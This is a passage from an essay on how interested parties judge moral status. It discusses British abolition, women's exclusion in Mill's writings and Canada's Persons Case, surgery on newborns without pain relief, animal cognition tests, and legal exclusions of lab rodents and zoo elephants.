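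An older dispute is whether Britain sacrificed anything. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in 1944 that the sugar colonies were already in decline and that abolition served British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape regard this as discredited, since both the slave trade and sugar production were near their peaks. The Victorian Web quotes the historian Howard Temperley's view that Britain would apparently have gained most by expanding the slave trade. In *Gunboat Abolitionism*, Blackburn gives more weight to politics. He writes that by 1807 Parliament expected the United States to end slave imports the following year and didn't want the Americans to take the moral credit. That may help explain the timing, but it can't explain decades of expense. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan, who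 found that members of Parliament voted against ending the naval patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle.

Britain is a counterexample, but most of the people who changed the policy weren't those with the most to lose. Kaufmann and Pape trace the campaign to Protestants outside the established Church, who thought God would punish England for slavery along with its other sins. The three largest of these sects made up only about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807, but politics was so evenly balanced that their support could matter a great deal. Some supporters knowingly accepted losses, including 769 Sheffield cutlers who petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 although they expected to sell fewer goods in Africa. Parliament had to outvote the slave-owners and then compensate them. It set aside £20 million, which went to some 45,000 owners, according to the New Statesman,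 and the people they had enslaved received nothing.

A change of mind about moral status wasn't enough either. Kaufmann and Pape report that by the mid-eighteenth century most Britons already thought slavery violated a right to liberty that belonged to all men. But no serious campaign against slavery began until the 1780s.

The public's willingness to pay also had limits. Until 1846, import duties that protected sugar grown by free workers in British colonies cost consumers over £5 million a year. Parliament then voted to equalise the duties, and *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* finds that consumers gained considerably from the increased trade with slave economies. Four years later, the House of Commons rejected a motion to withdraw the African squadron, so the navy went on chasing ships that carried slaves to Cuba while people in Britain bought the sugar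 that slaves grew there.

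## Women and newborns: criteria set without hearing those concerned

Unlike slave-owners and sugar merchants, the judges who kept women out of the Canadian Senate and the doctors who operated on newborn babies without painkillers had no calculable sum of money at stake. Most seem to have been sincere. Their errors lasted partly because the people they judged had no say in the matter or couldn't speak.

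### A joke about the rights of brutes

Thomas Taylor, a translator of Plato and Aristotle, anonymously published the pamphlet *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes* in London in 1792, the same year Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. He pretended that Wollstonecraft and Thomas Paine had convinced him, and that he was continuing their work by proving that animals have reason and are men's equals. He claimed to hope that somebody would soon do the same for vegetables and minerals. Readers were supposed to find rights for animals ridiculous and conclude that any argument for women's rights that led to them must be faulty.

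It isn't clear that Wollstonecraft's argument leads to rights for animals. She opens her first chapter by asking what raises man above the brute creation, and answers that it is reason. She then argues that women have reason too and that a bad education stunts it. This argument gives rights to dogs only if dogs reason, a claim Taylor had to add himself. Like Douglass sixty years later, Wollstonecraft relied on a firm line between humans and animals.

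Singer begins *All Animals Are Equal* with Taylor's pamphlet. He considers the reply that women can make rational decisions about the future as well as men can, whereas dogs can't understand voting. He agrees that dogs can't understand voting, but his principle of equal consideration doesn't require giving them the vote. Taylor's joke also depends on what readers already consider absurd, and in 1792 most of them would have found the idea of women in Parliament absurd too.

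### The "proper sphere"

Harriet Taylor Mill, in *Enfranchisement of Women* (1851), reported on a women's rights convention held in Massachusetts the previous October. Opponents of such meetings usually said that women's proper sphere was private and domestic life. She denied "the right of any portion of the species to decide for another portion" what its proper sphere is.

She thought the proper sphere for anyone is the largest and highest they can reach, and that only complete freedom to try can show what that is. Barring women from an occupation also stops them developing the abilities it needs, and their lack of those abilities then seems to justify barring them. She thought women had done well where they had been able to try. The law kept them out of the lowest offices of state, but some countries admitted them to the highest, and she named Elizabeth I, Isabella of Castile and Catherine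 of Russia. Her list contains only successes, but most queens came to power by birth or marriage, so their record is still some evidence of what women who weren't selected for talent could do.

When she asked why half the species should live for the sake of the other half, the only reason she could find was that "men like it". Part of the appeal was financial, since a husband could seize his wife's earnings and many men feared competition for jobs. But she stressed the benefit of being obeyed at home. She described a husband's power to settle every disagreement with his wife as the last tribunal in civilised life where the same person was both judge and party.

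Defenders of the arrangement replied that women weren't complaining. Taylor Mill answered that if women naturally preferred dependence, nobody would need laws to enforce it. She compared women who said they were content to condemned prisoners who declared their love for the king on the scaffold. Successful women writers who said they didn't want equality had an interest in saying so, because they depended on men's good opinion. Her argument anticipates Williams's point about acceptance that power produces. It also carries a risk, since nobody can contradict a reformer who explains away every contented woman. Taylor Mill largely avoids this because she wanted to remove the legal barriers, and a woman who preferred domestic life could still choose it.

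She noticed that reformers have interests too. The Chartists were campaigning for working men's right to vote, and she said that a Chartist who denied women the vote was one "only because he is not a lord". Yet in the same essay she calls the "Australian savage" idle and says that the people of Asia don't want political liberty, with no sign that she had consulted either.

### What nobody was in a position to know

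John Stuart Mill, who married Harriet Taylor in 1851, developed the argument about evidence after her death. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he answered people who said that women's nature suited them to obey by denying that anyone could know the nature of the two sexes, because people had only ever seen them in their existing relation. He compared women to a tree kept half in a hothouse and half in the snow, whose owners believe it grew that way by itself. To show that a difference was natural, one would first have to subtract everything that upbringing and circumstances might explain, and he thought nobody understood how character forms well enough to do this.

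Mill said women had given little testimony about themselves and that most of it was "suborned", as if someone had bribed the witnesses. A man's best source was usually his wife, but she was a single case, and Mill joked that you could almost work out what she was like from his opinions about women in general. She had also been taught to let him see only what he would find agreeable.

Mill also explained why men's power over women would outlast slavery. Few people in England had profited from slavery, and the rest could abhor it without losing anything. Every man, from the nobleman to the "clodhopper", held power over women and exercised it over the person closest to him, so there was no large group of men without a stake to outvote the others, as Parliament had outvoted the slave-owners. Mill agreed to let custom and general feeling count against him unless he could show "that my judge has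 been tampered with", which he thought would be the easiest part of his task.

Mill accepts that if nobody knows women's nature, he doesn't know that women are equal to men in every ability. He says this doesn't matter, because if women can't do something, there is no need to forbid it, and if they do it less well than men, competition will keep them out. A prohibition affects only those who could have succeeded. This is a very good argument against the prohibitions because it works whatever the facts about women turn out to be. But it depends on the excluded being able to compete for a place and show what they can do, which newborns can't.

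Neither essay is mainly about moral status. Most men who opposed votes for women thought it just as wrong to murder a woman as a man, and Taylor Mill concedes that men of conscience felt a strong duty to care for their wives' happiness. But if full moral status includes a claim to fair treatment, these men still denied women part of what that status requires.

### The Persons Case

In 1928 Canada's Supreme Court considered whether the Governor General could summon women to the Senate, a narrower question than is implied by the common claim that it ruled women were not persons. Section 24 of the British North America Act of 1867, which served as Canada's constitution, required him to summon "qualified persons". Five women from Alberta had petitioned for a ruling in August 1927: Emily Murphy, a police magistrate; Nellie McClung and Louise McKinney, who had sat in the province's legislature;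 Irene Parlby, a minister in its government; and Henrietta Muir Edwards of the National Council of Women.

The government asked the Court whether "persons" in section 24 included female persons. The Court took this to mean "Are women eligible for appointment to the Senate of Canada", and on 24 April 1928 all five judges answered no. According to Canadian Stamp News' *OTD*, the judges explicitly accepted that the word "persons" on its own would ordinarily include women.

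Chief Justice Francis Anglin, supported by three colleagues, relied mainly on the common law, under which women couldn't hold public office. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Persons Case* adds that they took the Act to have the same meaning in 1928 as in 1867. The judges reasoned that the Act's drafters would have stated any exception they wanted to make to such an old rule. Justice Lyman Duff rejected the common law argument but reached the same answer from the wording of the Act.

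It is hard to see what the judges gained beyond the share in male privilege that Mill attributed to every man. If *Barred from Seats* (1928), a report in New Zealand's Evening Post, is right, they weren't obliging the government either, because Mackenzie King's government was determined to admit women to the Senate anyway. Women could already vote in federal elections and sit in the House of Commons.

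The petitioners appealed to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, which was still Canada's final court of appeal. In *Henrietta Muir Edwards and others v The Attorney General of Canada* (1929), five British judges reversed the decision. They accepted most of Anglin's history. An archivist had searched the lists of colonial councillors and legislators up to 1867 and found no women. But the judges gave little weight to the fact that no woman had held or claimed such an office, because custom would have stopped women from claiming one. Mill had said much the same about women's silence.

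The judges put the burden of proof on those who wanted to exclude women. "Person" can include both sexes, and to anyone who asked why it should include women, they thought "the obvious answer is why should it not". They found no exclusion in the Act. Where a rule covered only men, the Act used the words "male British subject", as in a rule about voters in the district of Algoma. Another section allowed any "person" to use English or French in certain courts, and nobody supposed that only men could choose. The list of qualifications for senators didn't mention sex.

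Anglin had taken that list as a clue because it seemed to omit people who became British subjects by marriage. The judges in London pointed out that nobody had shown him an 1844 Act that naturalised foreign women who married British subjects. They also recalled that in May 1867 Mill had tried to get women the vote by replacing "man" with "person" in a bill before the Commons. The amendment failed, but it shows that a legislator of that year could use "person" specifically to include women.

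The judges called the Act "a living tree" that could grow, though not everyone thinks courts should read constitutions this way. Anglin may well have been right about what most politicians expected in 1867, and his history was better than Taney's in *Dred Scott*. Anglin's weakest step was to infer that because women had been excluded before, a general word in a new constitution must exclude them too.

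The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council expressly declined to decide anything about "the rights of women" and ruled only on their eligibility for a position that nobody has a right to. Something can also have legal personhood without moral status, since a company is a person in law for many purposes but doesn't matter for its own sake. The case is therefore much better evidence of how easily judges can treat people's absence from a position as a reason to keep them out of it than of Canadian judges thinking women didn't count morally.

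The verdict changed because women who had recently gained votes and offices could force the question and take it to judges further from Canadian custom. Those judges were men too, so members of the group that benefits can still decide fairly. People who have been excluded can still judge others badly. Taylor Mill's remark about the Chartist also fits Murphy and McClung, who both promoted the sterilisation of people they considered mentally defective, and Parlby, who was in Alberta's cabinet when the province passed a law permitting it in 1928.

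### Surgery on babies

Newborn babies can't petition anyone, and for much of the twentieth century many doctors dismissed their crying and pulling away as reflex. Surgeons often operated on newborns with very little anaesthetic. A common technique, which the anaesthetist Gordon Jackson Rees described in 1950, combined nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, with a drug that paralysed the baby's muscles. Some babies received only the paralysing drug.

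One reason was the belief that babies' nerves were too immature for pain. In 1941 the psychologist Myrtle McGraw reported on 75 children she had pricked with a pin at various ages. Some newborns barely reacted, and when others reacted more, she doubted that the higher parts of the brain were involved. Doctors also argued that many of a baby's nerve fibres lack myelin, a fatty sheath that speeds up signals. Anand and Hickey (1987), in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, answered that adults' pain signals also travel along fibres with little or no myelin. Signals may move more slowly in a baby, but they also travel a shorter distance.

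Doctors also feared the drugs. Anaesthetic gases could dangerously lower a small baby's blood pressure, and opioids such as morphine could stop its breathing. An anaesthetist who believed that a premature baby could feel pain might still have judged that a proper anaesthetic would kill it.

Because babies can't speak, mistaken beliefs and excessive caution were both hard to correct. Adults had settled a similar question forty years earlier, in the 1940s, when some doctors thought that curare, a paralysing drug, might also dull consciousness. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him completely with its active ingredient while they kept him breathing artificially. He told them afterwards that he had been fully conscious throughout. Babies couldn't give such a report, and if paralysed they couldn't cry either.

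Jeffrey Lawson was born very prematurely in February 1985 and had heart surgery at a children's hospital in Washington. The anaesthetist paralysed him with the drug pancuronium but gave him nothing for pain. Surgeons opened his chest, spread his ribs and tied off a blood vessel near the heart that should have closed after birth. He died about five weeks later. His mother, Jill Lawson, learned how the operation had been done only when she looked into his records after his death. A doctor she asked about it told her that nobody had shown that premature babies feel pain. She told her story publicly, and the *Washington Post* reported it in August 1986.

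By then Kanwaljeet Anand, a young doctor in Oxford, had noticed that premature babies returned from surgery in alarmingly poor condition. In January 1987, Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green published *Randomised Trial of Fentanyl Anaesthesia in Preterm Babies Undergoing Surgery* in the *Lancet*. They studied 16 premature babies who needed the same operation as Jeffrey Lawson. All 16 received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug, and eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid, at 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight.

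The babies who were not given fentanyl had a much larger stress response. Their levels of adrenaline, noradrenaline and several other hormones changed more, as did their blood sugar and lactate. On the second and third days after surgery, their urine contained more of a substance released when muscle breaks down. They also had more circulatory and metabolic complications.

Sixteen babies are too few to establish how often such complications occur, and stress hormones don't prove that anyone is in pain, since an unconscious body can also release them. But the trial made that uncertainty less important to the decision about whether to give opioids. Doctors had withheld them largely to keep babies safe, and the babies who received one in the trial did better by the doctors' own standards. The researchers could run the trial because the comparison group received what was then normal treatment,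 which also made the results uncomfortable.

In September 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics stated that doctors should not withhold anaesthesia from newborns merely because of their age or supposed immaturity. In 1992 Anand and Hickey published a trial of 45 newborns having heart surgery. Four of the 15 babies given a lighter anaesthetic died, and none of the 30 given a high dose of an opioid did.

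Later research has mostly confirmed that untreated pain matters to newborns, including after the operation. Taddio and colleagues (1997) studied 87 boys at their routine vaccinations and found that those circumcised as newborns, months earlier, reacted more strongly to the needle, although anaesthetic cream at the circumcision reduced the difference. *fMRI Reveals Neural Activity Overlap Between Adult and Infant Pain* (Goksan and colleagues, 2015) compared ten newborns with ten adults. Of the 20 brain regions that a mild poke activated in the adults, 18 were also activated in the babies. This counts against the idea that newborns merely have reflexes, though brain activity can't show what an experience is like.

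The evidence supports the doctors' fears about safety much better than their theory about nerves, and it doesn't show that more medication is always better. Anand himself led a trial of 898 premature babies on ventilators, published in 2004, which found that a continuous morphine infusion didn't reduce deaths or serious brain injury and made low blood pressure more common. In 2018, Hartley and colleagues stopped a trial of oral morphine for painful procedures after 31 babies, because the drug affected their breathing and showed no sign of relieving pain. Long or repeated anaesthesia in early childhood may also affect the brain, although a trial of 722 infants found no difference in IQ at age five after a single anaesthetic of less than an hour.

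### How far the doctors were interested judges

The doctors' best defence is that they were trying to save these babies' lives. Nobody profited financially from leaving out fentanyl, and doctors who thought newborns' lives unimportant would hardly have attempted heart surgery on them. They gave babies moral status but misjudged what babies could feel, and therefore what doctors owed them.

The doctors did have some interest in the answer. Someone had to explain a baby's death under anaesthetic, but no baby could complain afterwards of having felt pain. Operating must also have been easier for a doctor who believed that the patient felt nothing. These pressures would have pushed even a kind doctor towards that belief.

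The belief that newborns felt no pain can't alone explain why doctors withheld pain relief. Purcell-Jones and colleagues (1988) found that most British paediatric anaesthetists they surveyed thought newborns felt pain, but few gave them opioids after major surgery. A follow-up survey by de Lima and colleagues found that most gave them by 1995. The change came quickly compared with the end of slavery, and no group of doctors fought to keep the old method as Peru's colonists had fought to keep the forced labour of Indians. This suggests that self-interest contributed less to the problem than habit, fear and a lack of contrary reports.

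The fear was a reason to look for safer drugs and doses, and some doctors did. Robinson and Gregory reported in 1981 that they had used fentanyl successfully on premature babies having this operation, four years before Jeffrey Lawson had his. But a doctor who was sure that babies felt nothing had much less reason to look. Demanding evidence of babies' pain first also put the burden of proof on patients who couldn't speak and whom the anaesthetist had often paralysed.

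## Animals: tests revised after they were passed, and laws that exempt the animals most used

Doctors changed how they treated newborn babies within about ten years of getting better evidence. But critics of human exceptionalism say that when an animal passes a test meant to set humans apart, people tend to decide it was the wrong test.

It is sometimes right to revise a test after an animal has passed it. In the early 1900s a Berlin horse called Clever Hans appeared to do sums by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching the questioner, who moved very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans couldn't give the answer when the questioner didn't know it. Pfungst's objection didn't depend on Hans being a horse, since a child who got the answers this way wouldn't have been doing arithmetic either.

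This suggests a rule for judging whether a revised test is better or just more convenient. Whoever revises the test should be able to identify a fault that would matter no matter who had passed, and should be willing to apply the new test to humans and accept the result. If their only objection is that an animal they wanted to exclude passed, they are changing the test to protect a conclusion they already held.

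### Tools

Before 1960, scientists sometimes made a narrower claim than the one people often attribute to them, that only humans used tools. Kids Discover's *patience pays off* quotes an earlier president of the Royal Anthropological Institute, who granted that apes throw sticks and stones and crack nuts with stone hammers. According to the president, man differed in selecting "special forms for special uses", which nobody had seen an ape do.

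Jane Goodall saw wild chimpanzees using tools in the autumn of 1960, while studying them at Gombe in what is now Tanzania. In a notebook entry for 6 November, which the Jane Goodall Institute reproduces in *How Jane Changed Science Forever*, she described a chimpanzee poking a piece of straw into a termite mound, drawing it out covered with termites and picking them off with its lips. She also saw chimpanzees strip the leaves from twigs before using them, so they were making tools as well as finding them. Washington State University's *Meeting the Chimps* dates this to October. Louis Leakey, the palaeontologist who had sent her to Gombe, reportedly replied that scientists must now redefine man, redefine tools or accept chimpanzees as human.

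Nobody seriously chose the third option, accepting chimpanzees as human. It was reasonable for Leakey to redefine man, because he used toolmaking to help sort fossils. In 1964 he and two colleagues named a new species *Homo habilis*, or "handy man", partly because stone tools lay near the bones. If chimpanzees make tools too, toolmaking alone can't show that a fossil belongs in our genus, so palaeontologists need a better sign.

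It is harder to excuse someone who offered toolmaking as the reason humans matter more and then changed the requirement to making tools with other tools. The chimpanzees Goodall observed really had shaped an object for a purpose, so no fault in her observation justified the change. The new requirement also fits humans badly, since many people have never used one tool to make another, and nobody proposes testing people for it. Human technology is vastly more powerful than a twig, but a defender who relies on that difference has to explain why that much technology, and no less, gives someone a claim not to be killed.

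### Signing apes

In 1966 the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned more than a hundred signs. When she saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird", and seemed to have invented a new phrase. Francine Patterson later made similar claims for the gorilla Koko.

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to settle whether an ape could learn grammar. He taught signs to a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, after the linguist Noam Chomsky, who thought that only humans could master grammar. In *Can an ape create a sentence?* (1979), Terrace and colleagues analysed more than 19,000 of Nim's combinations of signs. Certain signs, such as "more", tended to come in a particular position, and this looked like simple grammar because neither memorisation nor habit could explain it.

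Then they studied the videotapes and found that his teachers' preceding utterances had prompted most of Nim's, and that he interrupted his teachers far more than a child interrupts adults. According to Columbia Magazine's *Hanging from the Language Tree*, Terrace went through films of Washoe and Koko frame by frame and found that their trainers had unintentionally prompted them too. He announced that Chomsky had been right.

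Terrace's revision meets the rule, because copying the teacher would be a fault in a child's sentences too, and his group compared Nim with children. He had also hoped for the opposite result. Some critics used the same rule against him, objecting that Nim might have done better with a more stable upbringing than a long series of teachers in a bare classroom. This is a fair complaint about the experiment, because a child raised as Nim was might also talk badly.

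In the later *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language*, Terrace argues that chimpanzees can't even learn words, because they sign only to get rewards and never simply to name things, as infants do. He had first said that apes fail at grammar, so the new test is easier than the old one. Most children pass it at about twelve months.

None of this settles how we should treat apes, since babies can't talk either.

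### Mirrors

In 1970 the American psychologist Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they threatened the reflection as if it were a stranger, but later they used it to examine their teeth and other parts of their bodies they couldn't normally see. He then anaesthetised four of them and put odourless red dye on an eyebrow and an ear. When they woke and looked in the mirror, they touched the marks, but monkeys given the same test did not. Gallup concluded that the chimpanzees recognised themselves and had some concept of self.

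Children in Western countries usually pass the mirror test by about the age of two. Scientists have also credited dolphins, Asian elephants, magpies and house crows with recognising themselves, according to *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* (2024). The most disputed candidate was the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish a few centimetres long that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish.

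In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019), Masanori Kohda and colleagues explain that they chose the wrasse because it is good at spotting odd marks on skin and has a motive to respond to them. They injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat, where a fish could see it only in a mirror. Wrasses bite the parasites they see on other fish, so the researchers would have counted it as a failure if a wrasse had bitten the mirror, as though its reflection were another fish. Three of the four fish they tested scraped their throats on the sand or rocks.

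Gallup objected that the mark looked like a parasite, which these fish have evolved to notice, and that the injection might have irritated the skin. He also suggested that a fish might have been scraping itself to alert its reflection, which it took for another fish. The primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), thought it took a generous interpretation to call the scraping self-inspection. A wrasse has no hand to touch the mark with, and observers can't easily tell whether it is looking at itself.

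The objection that the mark might itch was legitimate, since an itch would spoil the test for a chimpanzee too, and researchers could check it. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, tested 14 more fish with a brown mark, and all 14 scraped their throats, but only when they had a mirror. Blue and green marks, which look less like parasites, had no such effect. When the researchers injected the mark more deeply, fish scraped even without a mirror, which suggests that the usual injection hadn't been making them itch. Seeing another fish with the mark didn't make them scrape.

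Including the first experiment, 17 of 18 fish had passed the mark test. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023), Kohda's group say this 94 per cent pass rate was the highest of any species tested in large numbers. They also showed the fish photographs of themselves and of strangers. Before the fish had used a mirror, they attacked both. After passing the mark test, they were much less aggressive towards their own picture.

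Kohda and colleagues argued that scientists must either accept self-awareness in more animals or doubt that the mirror test measures it. They didn't claim that a wrasse thinks about itself as a person does. De Waal prefers to treat self-awareness as a matter of degree. The test may or may not measure self-awareness, but someone who rejects it because a fish passed must also stop citing it for chimpanzees and two-year-olds, or point to something they do that the fish doesn't. Gallup can at least try to show such a difference, since his chimpanzees used the mirror to explore their own mouths before anyone had marked them.

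Humans sometimes fail the test as well. Tanya Broesch and colleagues reported in 2011 that only two of 82 young children in Kenya passed a version of it, although some were as old as six. The researchers thought the other 80 probably recognised themselves but didn't know how to respond to a strange situation, so they did not conclude that these children had no sense of self. This was surely sensible, and an animal that fails an unfamiliar test deserves the same benefit of the doubt.

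### Mice that are not animals

Scientists who revise a test still have to argue about what an animal did. Legislators can avoid the argument by choosing a definition.

The Animal Welfare Act is the main federal law protecting animals in American laboratories. Government vets enforce it with unannounced inspections, and since 1970 laboratories have had to report how many animals they use and how many undergo pain. In the early 1970s the Department of Agriculture, which administers the Act, decided to exclude rats, mice and birds. A federal judge ruled in 1992 that this was arbitrary, but an appeals court threw out the case two years later because the plaintiffs had no standing. In 2000 the department settled another lawsuit by agreeing to start writing rules for those animals.

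Research organisations, including the National Association for Biomedical Research, lobbied Congress to stop this. They argued that the rules would burden laboratories with costs and paperwork, and that other oversight already protected most of the animals. Congress first blocked funding for the new rules. Then in 2002 Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina told the Senate that a mouse was better off in a clean laboratory than inside a snake. He got an amendment into a farm bill, and the Act's definition of "animal" now excludes rats, mice and birds bred for research.

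The Act still covers hamsters. Carbone (2021) points out in *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories* that the Act would also cover a mouse caught in the wild, but not her pups if she gave birth in the laboratory. No difference in what these animals can feel could explain this distinction, and Carbone reports that people no longer dispute that rodents can feel significant pain.

Nobody knows how many animals the definition leaves out, because laboratories don't have to report them to the government. Carbone obtained figures from 16 of the 30 institutions that receive the most money from the National Institutes of Health. In a year they used 5,560,824 rats and mice and 39,024 of the mammals that the Act covers, so rats and mice made up 99.3 per cent of the total. Laboratories across the country reported 780,070 covered animals. If rats and mice made up the same share nationally,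 American laboratories were using about 111.5 million of them a year. Carbone also estimated that 44.5 million of these underwent potentially painful procedures, assuming that this happens to rodents as often as to other species.

The total is very sensitive to the percentage. At 99.6 per cent it would be 195 million. Carbone's range starts at about 21 million, although his lowest percentage, 97.3, gives about 28 million. Other estimates are far lower. Taylor and Alvarez estimated that American research used 14.6 million animals of all kinds in 2015, and *Fracture Healing Research* gives a range of 11 to 23 million.

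Carbone acknowledges two weaknesses in his method. He sampled large academic centres and no private companies, and he counted animals that laboratories bred but never used in an experiment. The choice of sample may overstate the share of rats and mice. In Germany, they make up 97.9 per cent of the mammals in basic research but only 76.3 per cent in regulatory testing and routine production. Still, 16 institutions alone reported over five million rats and mice, which makes the lowest estimates hard to believe. The dispute affects the estimated number of rats and mice more than their share of the mammals used. Even if American laboratories used only 11 million, these would still be about 93 per cent of the mammals.

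Defenders of the exclusion are right that inspections cost money, and Carbone accepts that covering rodents might exceed the department's resources. But this is a reason for lighter inspections or a bigger budget. It doesn't justify letting laboratories leave mice uncounted, and without a count nobody can work out what inspecting them would cost. The definition may even encourage the use of mice. In Carbone's experience, administrators and scientists know that using more of the covered species brings more inspections, though he has no data on how much this affects their choices.

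Mice do have some protection, since laboratories with federal grants must follow separate rules. In *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories* (2021), Carbone complains that entire businesses and colleges fall under neither system.

The benefits of research are a better defence of using mice than of excluding them from legal protection. In May 1940 Howard Florey's team at Oxford gave eight mice a lethal dose of bacteria and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive. Someone could reasonably say that saving human lives justified the experiment. But anyone who says this accepts that the mice had interests to be outweighed, and so has a reason to record how many mice we use and how much they suffer.

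American slaughter law has a similar gap. The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 requires slaughterhouses to make cattle, pigs, sheep and "other livestock" insensible to pain before shackling or cutting them, with an exception for religious slaughter. The Department of Agriculture doesn't count poultry as livestock. A federal court in California agreed in 2008, and an appeals court then dismissed the case because the challengers had no standing. American slaughterhouses kill more than nine billion chickens a year and roughly 160 million cattle, pigs and sheep, so the Act leaves out about 98 per cent of these animals.

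The department does expect slaughterhouses to follow good commercial practice with birds, and Congress may have been thinking only of red meat in 1958. But the poultry industry has grown enormously since then, so extending the Act to chickens would now be expensive. It would also protect far more animals than it would have in 1958, which strengthens the case for including them.

### Happy's case

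Some lawyers have turned to the courts instead of legislatures. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group, files petitions for habeas corpus, a procedure in which a judge orders someone holding a prisoner to justify the detention. In 2018 it filed one seeking to have Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for decades, sent to a sanctuary. Happy had become the first elephant to pass the mirror test in 2005, when she repeatedly touched a white X on her forehead, according to The Swaddle's *A Zoo Elephant Named 'Happy' Is Not a Legal Person*.

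In June 2022, New York's highest court refused, by five votes to two, to grant habeas corpus to Happy, an elephant. Writing for the majority in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, DiFiore (2022) accepted that elephants are intelligent beings who deserve compassion. She held that their abilities were irrelevant to habeas corpus, which protects humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights". She therefore did not change the test after Happy had passed it, since on her view no ability could qualify an elephant for the writ.

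In dissent, Judge Jenny Rivera called this reasoning circular. The reasoning was accurate as a description of American law, because no court in the country had ever granted the writ to an animal. But the Nonhuman Rights Project was asking the court to extend the law, and the fact that the law covers only humans is not a reason to refuse.

DiFiore also argued that legal personhood often goes with the capacity to bear duties, which animals lack. In the other dissent, Judge Rowan Wilson answered that she was confusing those who can confer rights with those who can hold them. Infants and profoundly disabled adults have rights although they can't bear duties. DiFiore had partly anticipated this objection by writing that humans as a species can accept duties, whereas animals collectively can't. Wilson replied that nobody becomes party to a social contract because other members of their species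 have agreed to it. This is a legal version of the species overlap problem, and DiFiore's answer has the same weakness as basing a woman's moral status on abilities that only other people have.

The example of infants shows that a being can have rights without duties, but it doesn't show which rights an elephant has. Wilson argued that animals already have legal rights, because the law forbids people to torture dogs and every duty implies a right in someone else. But the law may also forbid people to demolish an old church, and the church has no rights. Kant would have said that the duty not to torture dogs is for the sake of humans. Wilson's inference works only if the law protects dogs for their own sake. That is plausible for cruelty laws, but he would have to show it separately for each kind of law.

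Wilson opened by recounting that in 1906 the zoo exhibited Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from the Congo, in the monkey house, and attendance doubled. Both dissenters also pointed out that judges had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property. DiFiore called the comparison of elephants with enslaved people "odious", although both dissenters had denied equating the two.

Judges in Michigan later gave a better reply when they rejected a petition for seven chimpanzees. Simpson (2025), in *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another "Personhood" Case*, quotes their argument that slavery was an atrocity because the law treated persons as property. On this view, a judge who freed a slave recognised that the slave had always been a person. This explains why slavery was wrong without implying anything about chimpanzees. But it also implies that the law can misclassify a person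 as property, so the legal status of chimpanzees as property can't show that this classification is right.

### Courts and legislatures

Other American courts have agreed with DiFiore. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court ruled against five elderly elephants without dissent. Colorado's statute lets any "person" seek habeas corpus, and the justices held that legislators would have said so plainly if they had meant to include animals. The Canadian judges of 1928 had reasoned similarly about women in the Senate, but the argument is far stronger in Colorado because the ordinary meaning of "person" includes women but not elephants. Taking the petitioners' evidence as true, the trial judge had accepted that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary, but this didn't affect whether they could use the writ.

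In July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear the chimpanzees' case. Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented, arguing that the lower court had misapplied social contract theory, according to WEMU's *Michigan Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in U.P. zoo* (2026). In October, Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, dismissed an appeal for five elephants with the sentence "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ." This is historically wrong, because enslaved people were chattels and some won their freedom through the writ. Kunselman adopted the trial judge's opinion, which doesn't depend on that sentence because it rests mainly on the word "person" in Pennsylvania's statute.

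DiFiore was most candid about what people stood to lose. She warned that a ruling for Happy could disrupt farming, medical research and pet ownership, and asked about cows, pigs and chickens, which live in much tighter confinement than Happy did. The Los Angeles Times article *Bronx Zoo elephant named Happy isn't a person, court rules* (2022) reports a similar warning from the zoo. The American Veterinary Medical Association and two other veterinary organisations filed a brief supporting the zoo. These consequences are a poor reason to think that Happy had no claim, because British sugar merchants could also have listed what they would lose from abolition. The chickens' tighter confinement may even be a reason to object to the farms.

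The consequences are a better reason to let legislators decide. A judge can only rule for or against one elephant, whereas a legislature can set minimum standards, phase out a practice over several years and compensate those who lose out. New York's legislators had already banned elephants from most entertainment acts. Judges also have to choose between experts on subjects that the judges may understand poorly. The zoo's chief vet thought moving Happy would endanger her health, while the petitioners' experts wrote about elephants in general and hadn't assessed her circumstances.

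But legislators are interested judges too. Only humans vote for them, and farmers and laboratories can lobby them, as researchers did before Congress excluded mice. They can still consult people with less at stake, as the British government did when it commissioned a scientific review of invertebrate sentience. Courts can't leave everything to legislators, at least in New York, because DiFiore conceded that judges there ultimately define the scope of the writ.

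Eugene Fahey was a judge on New York's highest court when it refused in 2015 to hear a case about a chimpanzee called Tommy. By 2018 he doubted that the refusal had been right, and in October 2026 he filed a brief for two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, Mari and Vaigai (*Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*).

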